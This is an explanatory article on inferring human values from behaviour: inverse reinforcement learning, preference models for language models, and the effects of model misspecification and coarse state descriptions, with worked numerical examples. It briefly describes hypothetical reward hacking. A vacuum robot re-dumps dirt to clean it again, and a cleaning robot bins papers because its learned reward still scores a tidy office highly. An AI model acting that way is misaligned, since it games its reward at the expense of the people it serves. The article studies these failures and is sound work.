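# Inferring human values from behaviour with models at the wrong level of description

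## Learning what people want from what they do

Value learning means building a machine that infers what people want from evidence, so that nobody has to write it all down in advance. The evidence is usually behaviour, such as the route a driver takes, the answer a reader prefers, or the film somebody switches off. The most developed mathematical version is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from an agent's actions. A reward function assigns each state of the world or each action a number for how much the agent wants it. This is a crude simplification of human values, but nearly all the formal work uses it.

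A machine of this kind needs a model of the world and a model of the person, and it can only reach conclusions that those models can express. Much of the trouble with value learning comes from this limit. For example, if the model of the person has no variable for beliefs, the machine cannot conclude that the person was mistaken. A machine whose model describes roads only by length and speed limit cannot learn, from any amount of driving data, that someone takes a longer route to avoid the hospital where their father died.

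### Why infer a reward function at all

The alternative is to write the reward function by hand, which works for some tasks. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give chess as an easy case, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The reward is harder to write for most tasks. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot is rewarded for each piece of dirt it cleans up, so its best plan is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it again.

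Driving is an everyday example of how hard it is to write a reward function. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays off the kerb and well away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and tries not to change lanes too often. Whoever writes the reward function has to give each of these a weight. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) admitted that they could drive competently but did not believe they could state those weights. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjust the weights by hand until the machine behaves acceptably. When people teach a teenager to drive, they use the much easier method of driving while the teenager watches.

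The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the general problem in a conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to use them to find out what a natural system such as an animal is optimising, and to pass a skill from an expert to a machine. Russell later proposed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a way to give very capable AI systems the right goals. The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans think this approach is promising but full of pitfalls. They note that any record of human behaviour is potential evidence for IRL, from social network logs to history books, whereas ordinary machine learning needs people to label examples for each task.

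### The set-up

The standard formalism is the Markov decision process, which breaks a situation into parts. A **state** describes how things stand at one moment, such as the position and speed of a car. An **action** is something the agent can do there, such as turning the wheel. The **transition function** gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. The **reward function** R measures how much the agent wants what happens. A **discount factor**, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A **policy** gives the action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action.

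Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given and looks for a good policy. IRL runs the other way: the learner sees the policy, or a sample of actions from it, and looks for the reward function. To do so it needs a **behavioural model**, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their actions. Given one, the inference is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × ∏ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)

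Here P(R) is the prior, the probability the learner assigns to a reward function before observing any behaviour. Each factor in the product is the probability that a person with that reward function would take action aᵢ in state sᵢ. The learner multiplies this product by the prior for every candidate, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced this version. It returns a probability distribution over reward functions, whereas the earlier algorithms returned only one reward function.

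The calculation is simple to state but takes a lot of computation. To find out how a person with reward function R would act, the learner has to solve that person's planning problem, and repeat this for each candidate reward function, so most real systems approximate. The behavioural model, P(a | s, R), matters more here than the amount of computation. The learner uses this model to interpret all its evidence, and usually takes the model's form for granted.

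### Three models of how people choose

Nearly all work in IRL uses one of three behavioural models, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares. All three depend on Q(s, a), the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then continues in some specified way.

The earliest work assumes **optimality**, meaning that the person always takes an action with the highest Q, where Q is calculated as if they will act perfectly afterwards. This model gives every inferior action a probability of zero, so if the person makes a single mistake, Bayes' rule permanently eliminates their true reward function.

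**Boltzmann rationality** allows for slips:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available in the state. The probability of an action grows exponentially with its value, and β sets how reliably the person chooses the best one. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows their choices approach optimal. With β = 1, an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

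**Maximum causal entropy** assumes that the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their own choices random (the entropy of the policy). The formula looks like Boltzmann's, but its Q assumes that the person will keep choosing with some randomness later, whereas Boltzmann's assumes perfect choices from the next step onward. Skalse and Abate explain why this model might suit real people. Suppose one train goes direct, and another route is slightly faster if the traveller makes every connection. Someone who knows that they sometimes miss connections may well take the direct train, although a perfect traveller would not.

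The models can disagree even in very simple cases. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. The Boltzmann model splits the probability at each junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. For the drive back from B to A the figures come out differently, though nothing about the routes has changed. Their own model compares whole routes and gives each a third. (The causal version came later, to deal with settings where chance affects what happens next. On a fixed road map the two coincide.)

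Ziebart and colleagues then tested their model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 12 weeks of GPS data covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each road by features such as type, speed and number of lanes, learned how much weight the drivers gave each feature, and predicted routes the model had not seen. The model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the driver's actual route by distance, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann version and 72.4% for a simple estimate of the fastest route. Learning the drivers' preferences clearly improved the predictions, while the two behavioural models differed by only 1.5 percentage points.

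Economists had been working on the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust show that the economists' usual model and maximum causal entropy yield the same formula for the probability of a choice. But Bayesian IRL with the Boltzmann model treats a departure from the best action as an error, while the economists' model assumes that the person chose the best action given something they could see and the observer could not. If a driver takes the slower road, the first interpretation is that they made a mistake, and the second is that they knew about something like roadworks. The difference may hardly matter for predicting the next trip, but it matters a good deal for working out what the driver wanted.

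### The walk to the closed café

Steinhardt and Evans give an example of how the inference can go wrong. Someone walks from their house to a café that has already closed, and an observer tries to infer what they wanted.

Suppose the learner considers two reward functions. Under the first, the person wants a drink, which is worth 3, and the effort of walking is worth −1. Under the second, the person wants a walk, so walking is worth 1 and the drink is worth 0. Staying at home is worth 0 under both. The learner initially considers the first reward function three times as likely as the second, and uses the Boltzmann model with β = 2.

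Suppose the learner's model gives the person full knowledge of the world, as the standard set-up does. The learner then assumes the person knew the café was closed. For somebody who wants a drink, setting out has a value of −1, because the trip takes effort and brings no drink, and the formula gives it a probability of 12%. For somebody who wants a walk, the probability is 88%. Applying Bayes' rule, the learner becomes 71% confident that the person wanted a walk. A learner that allows for the person's belief that the café was open reaches a different conclusion from the same observation.

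| What the learner assumes | Chance of setting out, if they want a drink | Chance of setting out, if they want a walk | Conclusion: they wanted a walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person knows the café is closed | 12% | 88% | 71% |
| The person thinks the café is open | 98% | 88% | 23% |

The calculation in the upper row is correct, but the learner had no hypothesis in which the person wants a drink and is wrong about the opening hours, so it shifted probability to the best explanation it had. Assuming that the person is more competent makes the error worse. At β = 4, the same learner assigns a 95% probability to the person wanting the walk. A household assistant built on this inference would suggest routes through the park instead of checking the opening hours.

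### The same inference in language models

Companies that train language models on human preferences make the same inference from a different kind of behaviour. A rater reads two answers to one prompt and picks the better. The prompt and its two answers are the state, the pick is the action, and the unknown reward function gives each answer a score r. The usual behavioural model is the Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons:

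P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is Boltzmann's formula with two actions and β = 1. If A scores one point higher than B, the rater picks A 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, 95% of the time. In the classic method, developers fit a second neural network, the reward model, to a large collection of such picks, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. As in the café example, people can choose on the basis of a false belief. A rater may prefer the more confident of two answers because they missed the error in it, and under the formula, the pick still counts as evidence that they like what they chose.

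### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How good the inferred reward function has to be depends on what the machine will do with it. **Narrow value learning** aims for a reward function good enough for a particular task. **Ambitious value learning** aims for one good enough that a machine could optimise it without limit and people would be happy with the result.

Abbeel and Ng's method lets a machine perform about as well as an expert without finding out what the expert wants. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). For driving, φ(s) might include whether the car has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane. The value of a policy is then w · μ, where μ is the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. If the machine's μ is within ε of the expert's, its performance is also within ε of the expert's, whatever the true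 weights are, provided they are not too large. If the features miss part of what the expert cares about, the shortfall in performance grows only in proportion to the size of the missing part.

Narrow applications can also be very large. Rawat and Rust describe work on Google Maps that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. As far as they know, it is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning. When the function is wrong about a traveller's preferences, the traveller loses some minutes or gets a hillier route than they wanted.

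Matching the expert is not enough if the goal is a machine that does better than people can. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines the ambitious aim as learning from behaviour a function that captures what humans care about, so that a more capable optimiser could make the world better for them than they could themselves. Such an optimiser will bring about situations that no human demonstrator was ever in, where it has no expert's μ to match and must rely on the inferred reward function alone. The essay assumes unlimited computing power and the ability to observe a person in any simulated environment, even with fake memories, and considers only whether the right function could then be defined.

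One objection is that people contradict themselves, so there is no true function to find. In the discussion under the essay, a defender answered that one could rank all possible courses of action, take the best, and choose a function that makes it optimal. A sceptic replied that the ranking would itself require many difficult judgements, and that "best" still needed explaining. If one grants the ranking, a suitable function does exist, but the defender gave no way to infer the ranking from what people do.

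For either aim, the inference can fail in three ways. First, the model space (the set of hypotheses about the person and the world that the learner can represent) may not contain a true hypothesis, as happened at the café. This is called misspecification. Second, the reward function may not be identifiable, meaning that several hypotheses fit the behaviour equally well, however much of it the learner sees. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so a learner that assumes the person acts optimally can never rule it out. Third, the learner may have too little data or the wrong kind, such as a few minutes of clicks from each of a million strangers when the question is what one of them has been working towards for years.

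## What happens when no model in the space is true

In the closed café example, more observations of the same kind would only have made the learner more confident in its wrong answer. Statisticians worked out the general reason from the 1960s onwards, mostly without considering human values.

In statistics, a model is a family of probability distributions. A value learner's model space is such a family because each hypothesis about the person assigns a probability to everything they might do. The model is well-specified if the family contains the distribution that generates the data, and misspecified otherwise. The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives this definition in *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026), and adds that people should very rarely think their model is well-specified. Misspecification is therefore normal, and the important question is when it does harm.

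### Noise, overfitting and non-identifiability

Misspecification is easy to confuse with other sources of error, such as noise. Suppose someone drinks tea on 70% of mornings and coffee on the others, at random. Nobody can predict for certain what they will drink tomorrow, but a model that includes the hypothesis "tea with probability 70%" is still well-specified, and a learner using it will find the right figure.

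Overfitting happens when a model is too flexible for the amount of data. A learner that has seen ten mornings and fits a separate habit for each day of the week will mistake accidents for habits. Another year of mornings corrects this. But misspecification can cause errors even when data are plentiful, as Steinhardt points out in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*.

No amount of data removes non-identifiability either, but in that case the learner's probabilities remain spread across the hypotheses that fit, which shows that it is uncertain. A misspecified learner usually becomes confident in one hypothesis.

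### Where the probability goes

To say which false hypothesis the learner will settle on, statisticians use the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If g is the true distribution and f is a hypothesis, the divergence is

D(g‖f) = E[log(g(X) / f(X))]

where the average E is over data X drawn from g. It measures how much less probable f makes the data, on average, than the truth does. It is zero if f and g are the same distribution and positive otherwise.

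Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) explain why this quantity determines which hypothesis fits best. As observations accumulate, the average log-probability that a hypothesis gives them approaches E[log g(X)] − D(g‖f). The first term is the same for every hypothesis, so the one with the smallest divergence fits best. For a Bayesian learner comparing two hypotheses, the odds in favour of the one with the smaller divergence grow exponentially with the number of observations, at a rate equal to the difference between the two divergences.

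Suppose the tea drinker has tea on half of all mornings, but the learner's only hypotheses are 30% and 60%, which it initially considers equally likely. Their divergences from the truth are 0.087 and 0.020 respectively. After 100 mornings, 50 of them with tea, the odds are about 790 to 1 in favour of 60%. After 200 mornings with the same proportion, they are about 630,000 to 1. The learner is now practically certain of a false hypothesis, and more data like this would make it more certain.

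*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that a Bayesian learner's posterior (its probabilities after seeing the data) ends up confined to a set of hypotheses that may contain more than one, and that it need not settle down within the set. For example, a person might choose tea over coffee on 50% of mornings, while the learner's only hypotheses are 40% and 60%, which are equally far from the truth. Each tea multiplies the odds on 60% by 1.5, and each coffee divides them by 1.5. An excess of ten teas, which is not unusual over 100 mornings, turns even odds into 58 to 1. A later run of coffees can reverse them, so the learner keeps swinging from one confident error to the other for as long as it watches.

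The closest hypothesis may still be right about the quantity of interest. White (1982) examined maximum likelihood, which chooses the hypothesis that makes the data most probable. When the model is misspecified, the estimate still converges to a definite limit, which may or may not be correct for that quantity. In *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, a review of White's later book on the subject, Shalizi notes that a model can be correct about averages while being wrong about the distribution as a whole.

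Even when a learner with a wrong model finds the right answer, its stated confidence can be badly off. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, give the example of a learner that assumes measurements scatter around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 3, the learner still finds the right mean, but its 95% intervals are a third of the proper width. They contain the true mean only about 49% of the time, however many measurements the learner takes.

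The same false precision appears in real data. In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Richard Berk (not the Robert Berk who wrote the 1966 paper) and colleagues (2014) fitted a linear model of homelessness to data from 505 Los Angeles census tracts. With the usual standard-error formula, which assumes the model is true, the estimated effect of industrial buildings was 2.8 standard errors from zero. With a formula that stays valid when the model is wrong, it was 1.5, which most researchers would not accept as evidence of an effect.

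### A straight line through a curve

In Steinhardt's main illustration, the learner fits a straight line to data that lie on a parabola. Suppose y = x² exactly, and the model space contains only straight lines. The best line has the smallest average squared error. Its slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x, and its intercept is the mean of y minus the slope times the mean of x.

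If the data are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the averages of x, x² and x³ are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The covariance of x and x² is 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12 and the variance of x is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, so the slope is 1 and the intercept is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. If the data are spread evenly from 1 to 2, the averages are 3/2, 7/3 and 15/4. The covariance is 1/4 and the variance is still 1/12, so the slope is 3 and the intercept is −13/6.

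| Where the data lie | Best line | Variation in y that the line explains | Prediction at x = 3 (truth: 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | y = x − 1/6 | 94% | 2.8 |
| 1 to 2 | y = 3x − 13/6 | 99% | 6.8 |
| 0 to 2 | y = 2x − 2/3 | 94% | 5.3 |

These calculations assume unlimited data, so more points from the same interval would not change the fitted lines. Each line fits its own interval very well, but the slopes differ by up to a factor of three. None of them is the true slope, because the slope of x² changes with x.

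Buja and colleagues prove in general that the best line depends on where the x values lie if and only if the true relationship is not linear. Two studies can therefore use the same variables and model and reach different estimates without either making a calculation error. Buja and colleagues also point out that misspecification is harder to notice over a narrow range of x values. A line fitted to the parabola between x = 1 and x = 1.1 is off by at most 0.002 in that range, so a little measurement noise would hide the error.

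### A fitted variable called "utility"

A value learner faces a further difficulty because it must infer a quantity that nobody observes. Steinhardt describes models with an input x, an output y and a latent variable z between them. For a shopper, x might be the price and the customer's age, y the purchase, and z the customer's utility function (how much they want each product). The learner adjusts the model until it predicts y well from x, then takes the model's z as its estimate of the utility function.

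The parabola had no true slope to get wrong, but a shopper may well have real preferences. Good predictions don't show that a model has found them, because the learner checked only its predictions of y. Steinhardt calls the assumption that it has found them "a notational sleight of hand". The designer named z "utility" in the hope that it would be the shopper's utility, but z can be whatever helps the model predict.

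Steinhardt's example is a shop's record of drinks sales that leaves out the temperature. Suppose a customer chooses a cold drink over a hot one 90% of the time on warm days and 20% of the time on cool days. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the cold drink is worth 2.2 more than the hot one on warm days and 1.4 less on cool days. If half the days are warm, the customer chooses cold drinks 55% of the time overall, and a model without temperature estimates the difference at 0.2. This implies that the customer hardly minds which drink they get, although they have a strong preference every day. If four days in five are warm, the estimate for the same customer is 1.2, a clear preference for cold drinks. As with the parabola, the answer depends on when the shop collected its data.

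The model can absorb the missing variable by pulling the utilities closer together. It may also give less certain estimates of what customers want, or rely on something that correlates with the weather. If the data include who was wearing sunglasses, the model will probably assign people in sunglasses a stronger preference for cold drinks. This predicts sales quite well, but the predictions will get worse if the shop hands out free sunglasses in January.

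Steinhardt expects some mixture of these effects in practice. He mentions timber auctions as a more consequential example. The designer of a new auction has to know what the bidders value to predict how they will bid under the new rules, but past bids alone may be consistent with several wrong accounts of those values.

### A preference that comes out backwards

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut for training language models on human preferences, is a recent example. It adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model, and treats an answer as better the more its probability has risen since the start of training. Each setting of the language model's parameters therefore implies a reward function. But the model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, so most reward functions don't correspond to any setting.

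*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO finds the closest reward function the model can express, weighting each pair of answers by how often raters compared it. The paper's smallest example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The model has one adjustable number, which can only raise A's reward and lower B's by the same amount, or the reverse. C's reward stays at 0.

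Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. Raters prefer A by a margin of 1, so training raises A's score to about 1. This forces the score of B, the best answer, down to about −1, which puts B last. The trained model gives worse answers on average than it did before training, even though the raters chose exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes and the data were unlimited. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the same calculation puts B first.

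The example does not show how often such reversals happen in real language models, because these have billions of parameters and the mathematics assumes that training keeps the model close to its starting point. Gopalan and colleagues propose adding auxiliary variables, which let the model represent reward functions it could not represent before. In their experiments on real language models, DPO with these variables matched held-out human preferences better than ordinary DPO.

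### Alice puts off her paper

Steinhardt and Evans simulated the problem for a person who procrastinates. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, for a reward of −1, or relaxes, for a reward of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. If she misses the deadline, she gets nothing. She relaxes for eight days and does the work on the ninth.

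The learner knows the cost of work and has to infer R, how much Alice cares about the paper. Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of her. With the first, the Boltzmann model, the learner also has to infer how reliably she chooses. The second adds the possibility of hyperbolic discounting, which means giving extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. Someone who counts tomorrow's effort at half its true size will always prefer to start tomorrow, and will face the same choice again when tomorrow comes.

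After Alice relaxes for six days, the first model assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that the paper isn't worth the trouble to her. An optimal person with R above 1 would work on day one, since waiting only makes the reward smaller, and one with R below 1 would never work, so six idle days suggest that R is below 1. But Alice finishes the paper on day nine, which neither person would do. The model can then fit the whole sequence only if her behaviour is very random, so after nine days of observations its estimate of R is roughly back where it began.

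The second model never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring. Steinhardt and Evans add that the gap between the models would grow if the deadline were further away. An assistant using the first model would do the most harm around day six, when it might try to help by clearing the paper from her calendar.

The better result requires the modeller to suspect the right weakness in advance, and Alice's delay does not prove that she has it. In *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2019) consider an observer who sees only when people complete a task, not how its payoff varies from day to day. They prove that almost any degree of present bias can be made to fit the pattern of completion times, provided the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches. Perhaps Alice was waiting for a day when she felt like writing. The simulation ruled this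 out because the learner knew that working always reduced Alice's utility by 1.

### Judging a variable by what it predicts elsewhere

If fitting the data is not enough, a learner needs another test of whether it has inferred a latent variable well. Steinhardt proposes judging the inference by its predictions in a wide variety of situations, including counterfactual ones, which could have arisen but did not. The drinks model would have to predict sales in a heatwave, in January, and after the shop starts giving away sunglasses. It would fail this test, exposing the missing variable.

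The fitted utility function can differ from the real one and still pass the test, but only in parts that would not change the person's actions in any of the situations. An error in any other part would make some predictions wrong. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of somebody who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on the hundredth. The theory that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A theory that includes the goal could easily score lower if it is slightly wrong about how the person pursues it. But if the person were offered a short cut, the first theory would wrongly predict that they would turn it down.

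Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations*, proposed a similar criterion in statistics. They call a fitted quantity well-specified if its value does not depend on how the inputs are distributed. The slope fitted to the parabola fails this test, since it changes from 1 to 3 when the data move. An advantage of this version is that an analyst can partly check it by fitting the model separately to different portions of the data and seeing whether the value changes.

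The main drawback of the criterion is that counterfactuals are mostly unobserved. Steinhardt admits that it is unclear how to train a system to do well in situations for which nobody has data, and presents the criterion as a goal. Conversation is a partial remedy because an examiner can pose hypothetical cases, so he thinks the Turing test got something right. A statistical researcher commenting on the essay doubted that counterfactuals offer any way around misspecification, because predicting what would happen in an unobserved situation requires a model, and that model can be misspecified too.

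Even a complete set of counterfactuals may also fail to show what a person values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in many cases. Most people would still hesitate to say that he values it, and would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes. They rely on knowledge of addiction that his choices alone do not supply.

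### Is the real fault poor data?

Another commenter argued that Steinhardt is wrong to blame misspecification, because a well-specified model can also fail in new situations if it is trained on limited data. The commenter suggested that all these failures might instead come from having too little data or data that were not varied enough.

This is fair for the drinks shop, since a thermometer would have helped. But someone would still have to add temperature to the model, and the parabola shows that varied data alone are not enough. A learner that can only fit lines, given data from the whole range between 0 and 2, fits a third line that is as wrong as the others. If the model space includes quadratic curves, any three noise-free points are enough to identify the right curve, even if they all lie between 1 and 1.1. Varied data do make a bad fit easier to see, but this helps only if someone,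 or some part of the system, is looking for a bad fit and can change the model in response.

### Would a capable learner simply widen its model?

A third commenter addressed this point, arguing that working out what people value is a research project, so the learner has to be good enough at science to carry one out. A competent scientist would not keep fitting a straight line to data that obviously follow a parabola. The learner would try other kinds of curve, see that a quadratic fits far better, and continue in this way until it had a model that appeared well-specified.

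The objection is serious. Widening the model corrected the inference about Alice and improved DPO. It works best where a better model makes clearly better predictions, as with the parabola. A very capable AI system would be unlikely to overlook the effect of weather in a record of drinks sales.

Even a wide model space may leave out the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove that a learner whose space leaves out the truth will concentrate on the closest hypotheses it has, even with infinitely many parameters. Someone else in the discussion wondered whether a well-specified model of a human being is possible at all, short of simulating every neuron. That standard may be too strict, because a model can be right about what matters despite being wrong about other things. However, Skalse and Abate found in *Quantifying the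 Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function.

The learner also has to notice that its present model is failing, and Buja and colleagues warn that this is hard. When a model has many variables, the leftover errors tend to look the way the model predicts, whatever the truth is, so a misspecified model can still pass its checks.

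A learner that acts on its conclusions has a worse problem, because its actions affect what it sees next. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) reviews the extensive economics research on this problem. The result most relevant to the objection comes from *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), which analyses a decision maker that acts on one model and switches to a rival when the rival explains the data better by a large enough margin.

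Ba proves that a wrong model can survive this contest forever, even against the true model, if the actions people take because of it lead to outcomes that it predicts perfectly. An investor who is convinced that the stock market is terrible stays out of it and so never sees evidence to the contrary, while one who is too optimistic buys shares and gradually learns better. Like the pessimist, a household assistant that starts out sure its owner dislikes spicy food will never order any, and every mild meal the owner eats without complaint will fit its model.

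A learner can fall into the trap only if it is already nearly certain. Ba shows that if the initial beliefs are spread widely enough, there is always some rival model that would make the learner give up the wrong one. This supports designs in which a value learner begins very unsure and keeps experimenting or asking questions. But if the learner considers an unlimited number of rivals, one will eventually fit chance patterns in the data better than the truth does, and the learner may abandon even a correct model. Ba proposes capping the number of rivals and requiring a rival to fit better by a larger margin before the learner switches, though this also makes the learner slower to correct real mistakes.

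A learner that avoids these problems still chooses between models by how well they predict behaviour, and sometimes two models predict the same behaviour but imply different things about what the person wants. If Alice's learner had to infer how her costs varied from day to day, it could explain her delay as either procrastination or a sensible wait for a better day. Its model space would then include the truth, but it could not work out which explanation was right from when she finishes her papers.

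## Choosing how finely to describe the world

Before a learner can compare explanations of Alice's delay, it needs a way to describe her days. It could record only whether she worked or relaxed. It could add the hour, her mood and the weather, or in principle list the position of every molecule in the room. Each is a level of description. The choice matters because a reward function can assign different rewards only to situations that have different descriptions.

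### Merging states

Formally, a level of description is a map φ that takes each detailed state s to a coarser state φ(s). In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman call the detailed states "ground" states and the coarser ones "abstract" states. The map usually merges many states into one. If φ keeps only the price of a box of eggs, it maps all boxes with the same price to a single state, even if the hens were kept in different conditions.

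Suppose a person's true reward function R depends on the detailed state, but the machine can assign only one number to each group of merged states. The machine can still represent R exactly if merged states always have equal value, that is, if R(s) = R(s′) whenever φ(s) = φ(s′).

This rarely holds exactly, but a weaker condition is often enough. The best number the machine can give a group is the average reward of the states in it, weighted by how often each occurs in the data. The average stays right as long as it is the same when the machine acts. For every group z that the machine might bring about,

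E[R(s) | φ(s) = z, when the machine acts] = E[R(s) | φ(s) = z, in the data]

Suppose a cleaning robot describes a home office only as tidy or untidy. An untidy office is worth 0 to its owner. A tidy one is worth 2 if the papers are in the filing cabinet and −10 if they are in the bin. People who tidy by hand file the papers 95% of the time, so a tidy office is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4 on average, and the robot learns this figure correctly. It then finds that the bin is nearer than the cabinet and starts putting the papers in the bin. Every office it tidies this way is worth −10 to the owner, but the robot's reward function still assigns it 1.4.

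Merged states have equal value or not depending only on the map and the person. Their average value can also change with what the machine does, so the same description can be harmless in a system that only predicts and harmful in one that acts.

Small differences within a group do limited damage. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact merging is little use where no two situations are quite alike, and they prove limits on the harm from merging nearly equal states. In a simple version of such a limit, if rewards within each group differ by at most ε, and the machine still predicts the consequences of its actions in full detail, then its reward function is off by at most ε in any state. With a discount factor γ, its estimate of any policy's total reward is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), and the policy it prefers falls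 short of the best one by at most twice that. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the shortfall is at most 2. The two kinds of tidy study differ by 12, so this limit is far too loose to be useful for the cleaning robot.

### Knowing the best action without knowing its value

Researchers in reinforcement learning merge states to save computation. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five ways to do this, from finest to coarsest. The first preserves the rewards and transitions. The second preserves the value of each action under every policy, and the third preserves these values only for the best policy. The fourth preserves only the best action and its value. The fifth preserves only the best action, so it may merge two states in which the same action is best even if that action is worth far more in one than in the other.

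Walsh and colleagues summarise the consequences for planning. If a description preserves at least the best action and its value, a planner that uses it will find a policy that is also best in the detailed world. If it preserves only the best action, the planner can end up with a worse policy, and a machine that learns values by trial and error can settle on values that recommend the wrong action. In their small example world, each state has four variables: a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. The horizontal position alone determines the best action, but a planner that uses only that variable finds an inferior policy.

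A description can predict a person's behaviour perfectly and still lead a machine to choose badly for them. For example, a traveller at a railway station wants to get home, and on either of two platforms the best thing to do is board the next train. The train from platform 1 goes straight there, which is worth 10. The train from platform 2 goes a long way round, which is worth 2. A description that merges the platforms predicts perfectly what the traveller will do on either of them. Now a machine has to choose a platform for the traveller, and platform 2 is a shorter walk, worth an extra 1. Platform 1 is better by 10 to 3, but the merged description gives both platforms the same value, so the machine chooses platform 2 for the shorter walk.

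A description can be fine enough to predict what people do but too coarse to recover what they want. An engineer who already has a reward function can try a coarser description and see whether performance drops, but a value learner can't run this test because it is still trying to infer the reward function.

### The egg buyer

Suppose a shop sells expensive eggs, which always come from hens treated humanely, and cheap eggs, which always come from caged hens. A buyer chooses the expensive eggs 80% of the time. The learner records only the price and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the choices.

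Under that formula, an 80% probability of choosing the expensive eggs means they are worth ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.386 more to the buyer than the cheap ones. The learner has no other variable to explain this, so it infers a liking for high prices. After 10,000 choices the standard error is 1/√(10,000 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.025, so the estimate is about 55 standard errors from zero.

In fact the buyer dislikes paying more, with a weight of −0.6 on the higher price, and cares about the hens, with a weight of +1.986 on humane treatment. The two add up to the same 1.386. The learner's mistake shows only when the shop offers something new:

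| Offer | How often the buyer takes the dear eggs | What the learner predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Dear humane eggs or cheap caged eggs | 80% | 80% |
| Dear caged eggs or cheap caged eggs | 35% | 80% |
| Dear humane eggs or cheap humane eggs | 35% | 80% |
| Dear caged eggs or cheap humane eggs | 7% | 80% |

The learner's predictions are exactly right for the only offer in its data, so checking them against the shop's records would not reveal the error. In the drinks shop, the missing temperature blurred the customer's preference. Here the missing variable, whether the eggs are humane, varies with price, so the learner attributes the customer's preference entirely to price. An assistant that acted on this would look for the most expensive eggs. Every expensive box in the data was humane, but that may not be true in another shop.

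A learner with variables for both price and humane treatment would do better, though it still would not find the right weights. It would learn that the two weights add up to 1.386, but the records would not let it separate them. Suppose it starts with a normal distribution for each weight, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. After the 10,000 choices, its estimate for the price weight is 0.69 with a standard deviation of 1.41, and it assigns a 31% probability to the buyer disliking high prices. The estimate has the wrong sign, but the learner represents its uncertainty and can use it to choose what to ask next. If the shop then offers caged eggs at both prices and the buyer takes the more expensive ones 35 times out of 100, the price weight comes out at −0.62 with a standard error of 0.21, so these 100 choices establish its sign, which the earlier 10,000 could not.

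### Robots that notice a missing feature

The learner can ask about the hens only if it has a variable for them. Robotics researchers have tried to build machines that detect when such a variable is missing.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that carries a cup past a person, who pushes the arm away because it comes too close to their body. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but it has one for the cup's height above the table, which the push also reduces. A standard learner therefore concludes that the person wants the cup nearer the table. This is the egg buyer's problem again, except that the direction of the push is evidence against the learner's conclusion, because someone who wanted the cup lower would have pushed straight down.

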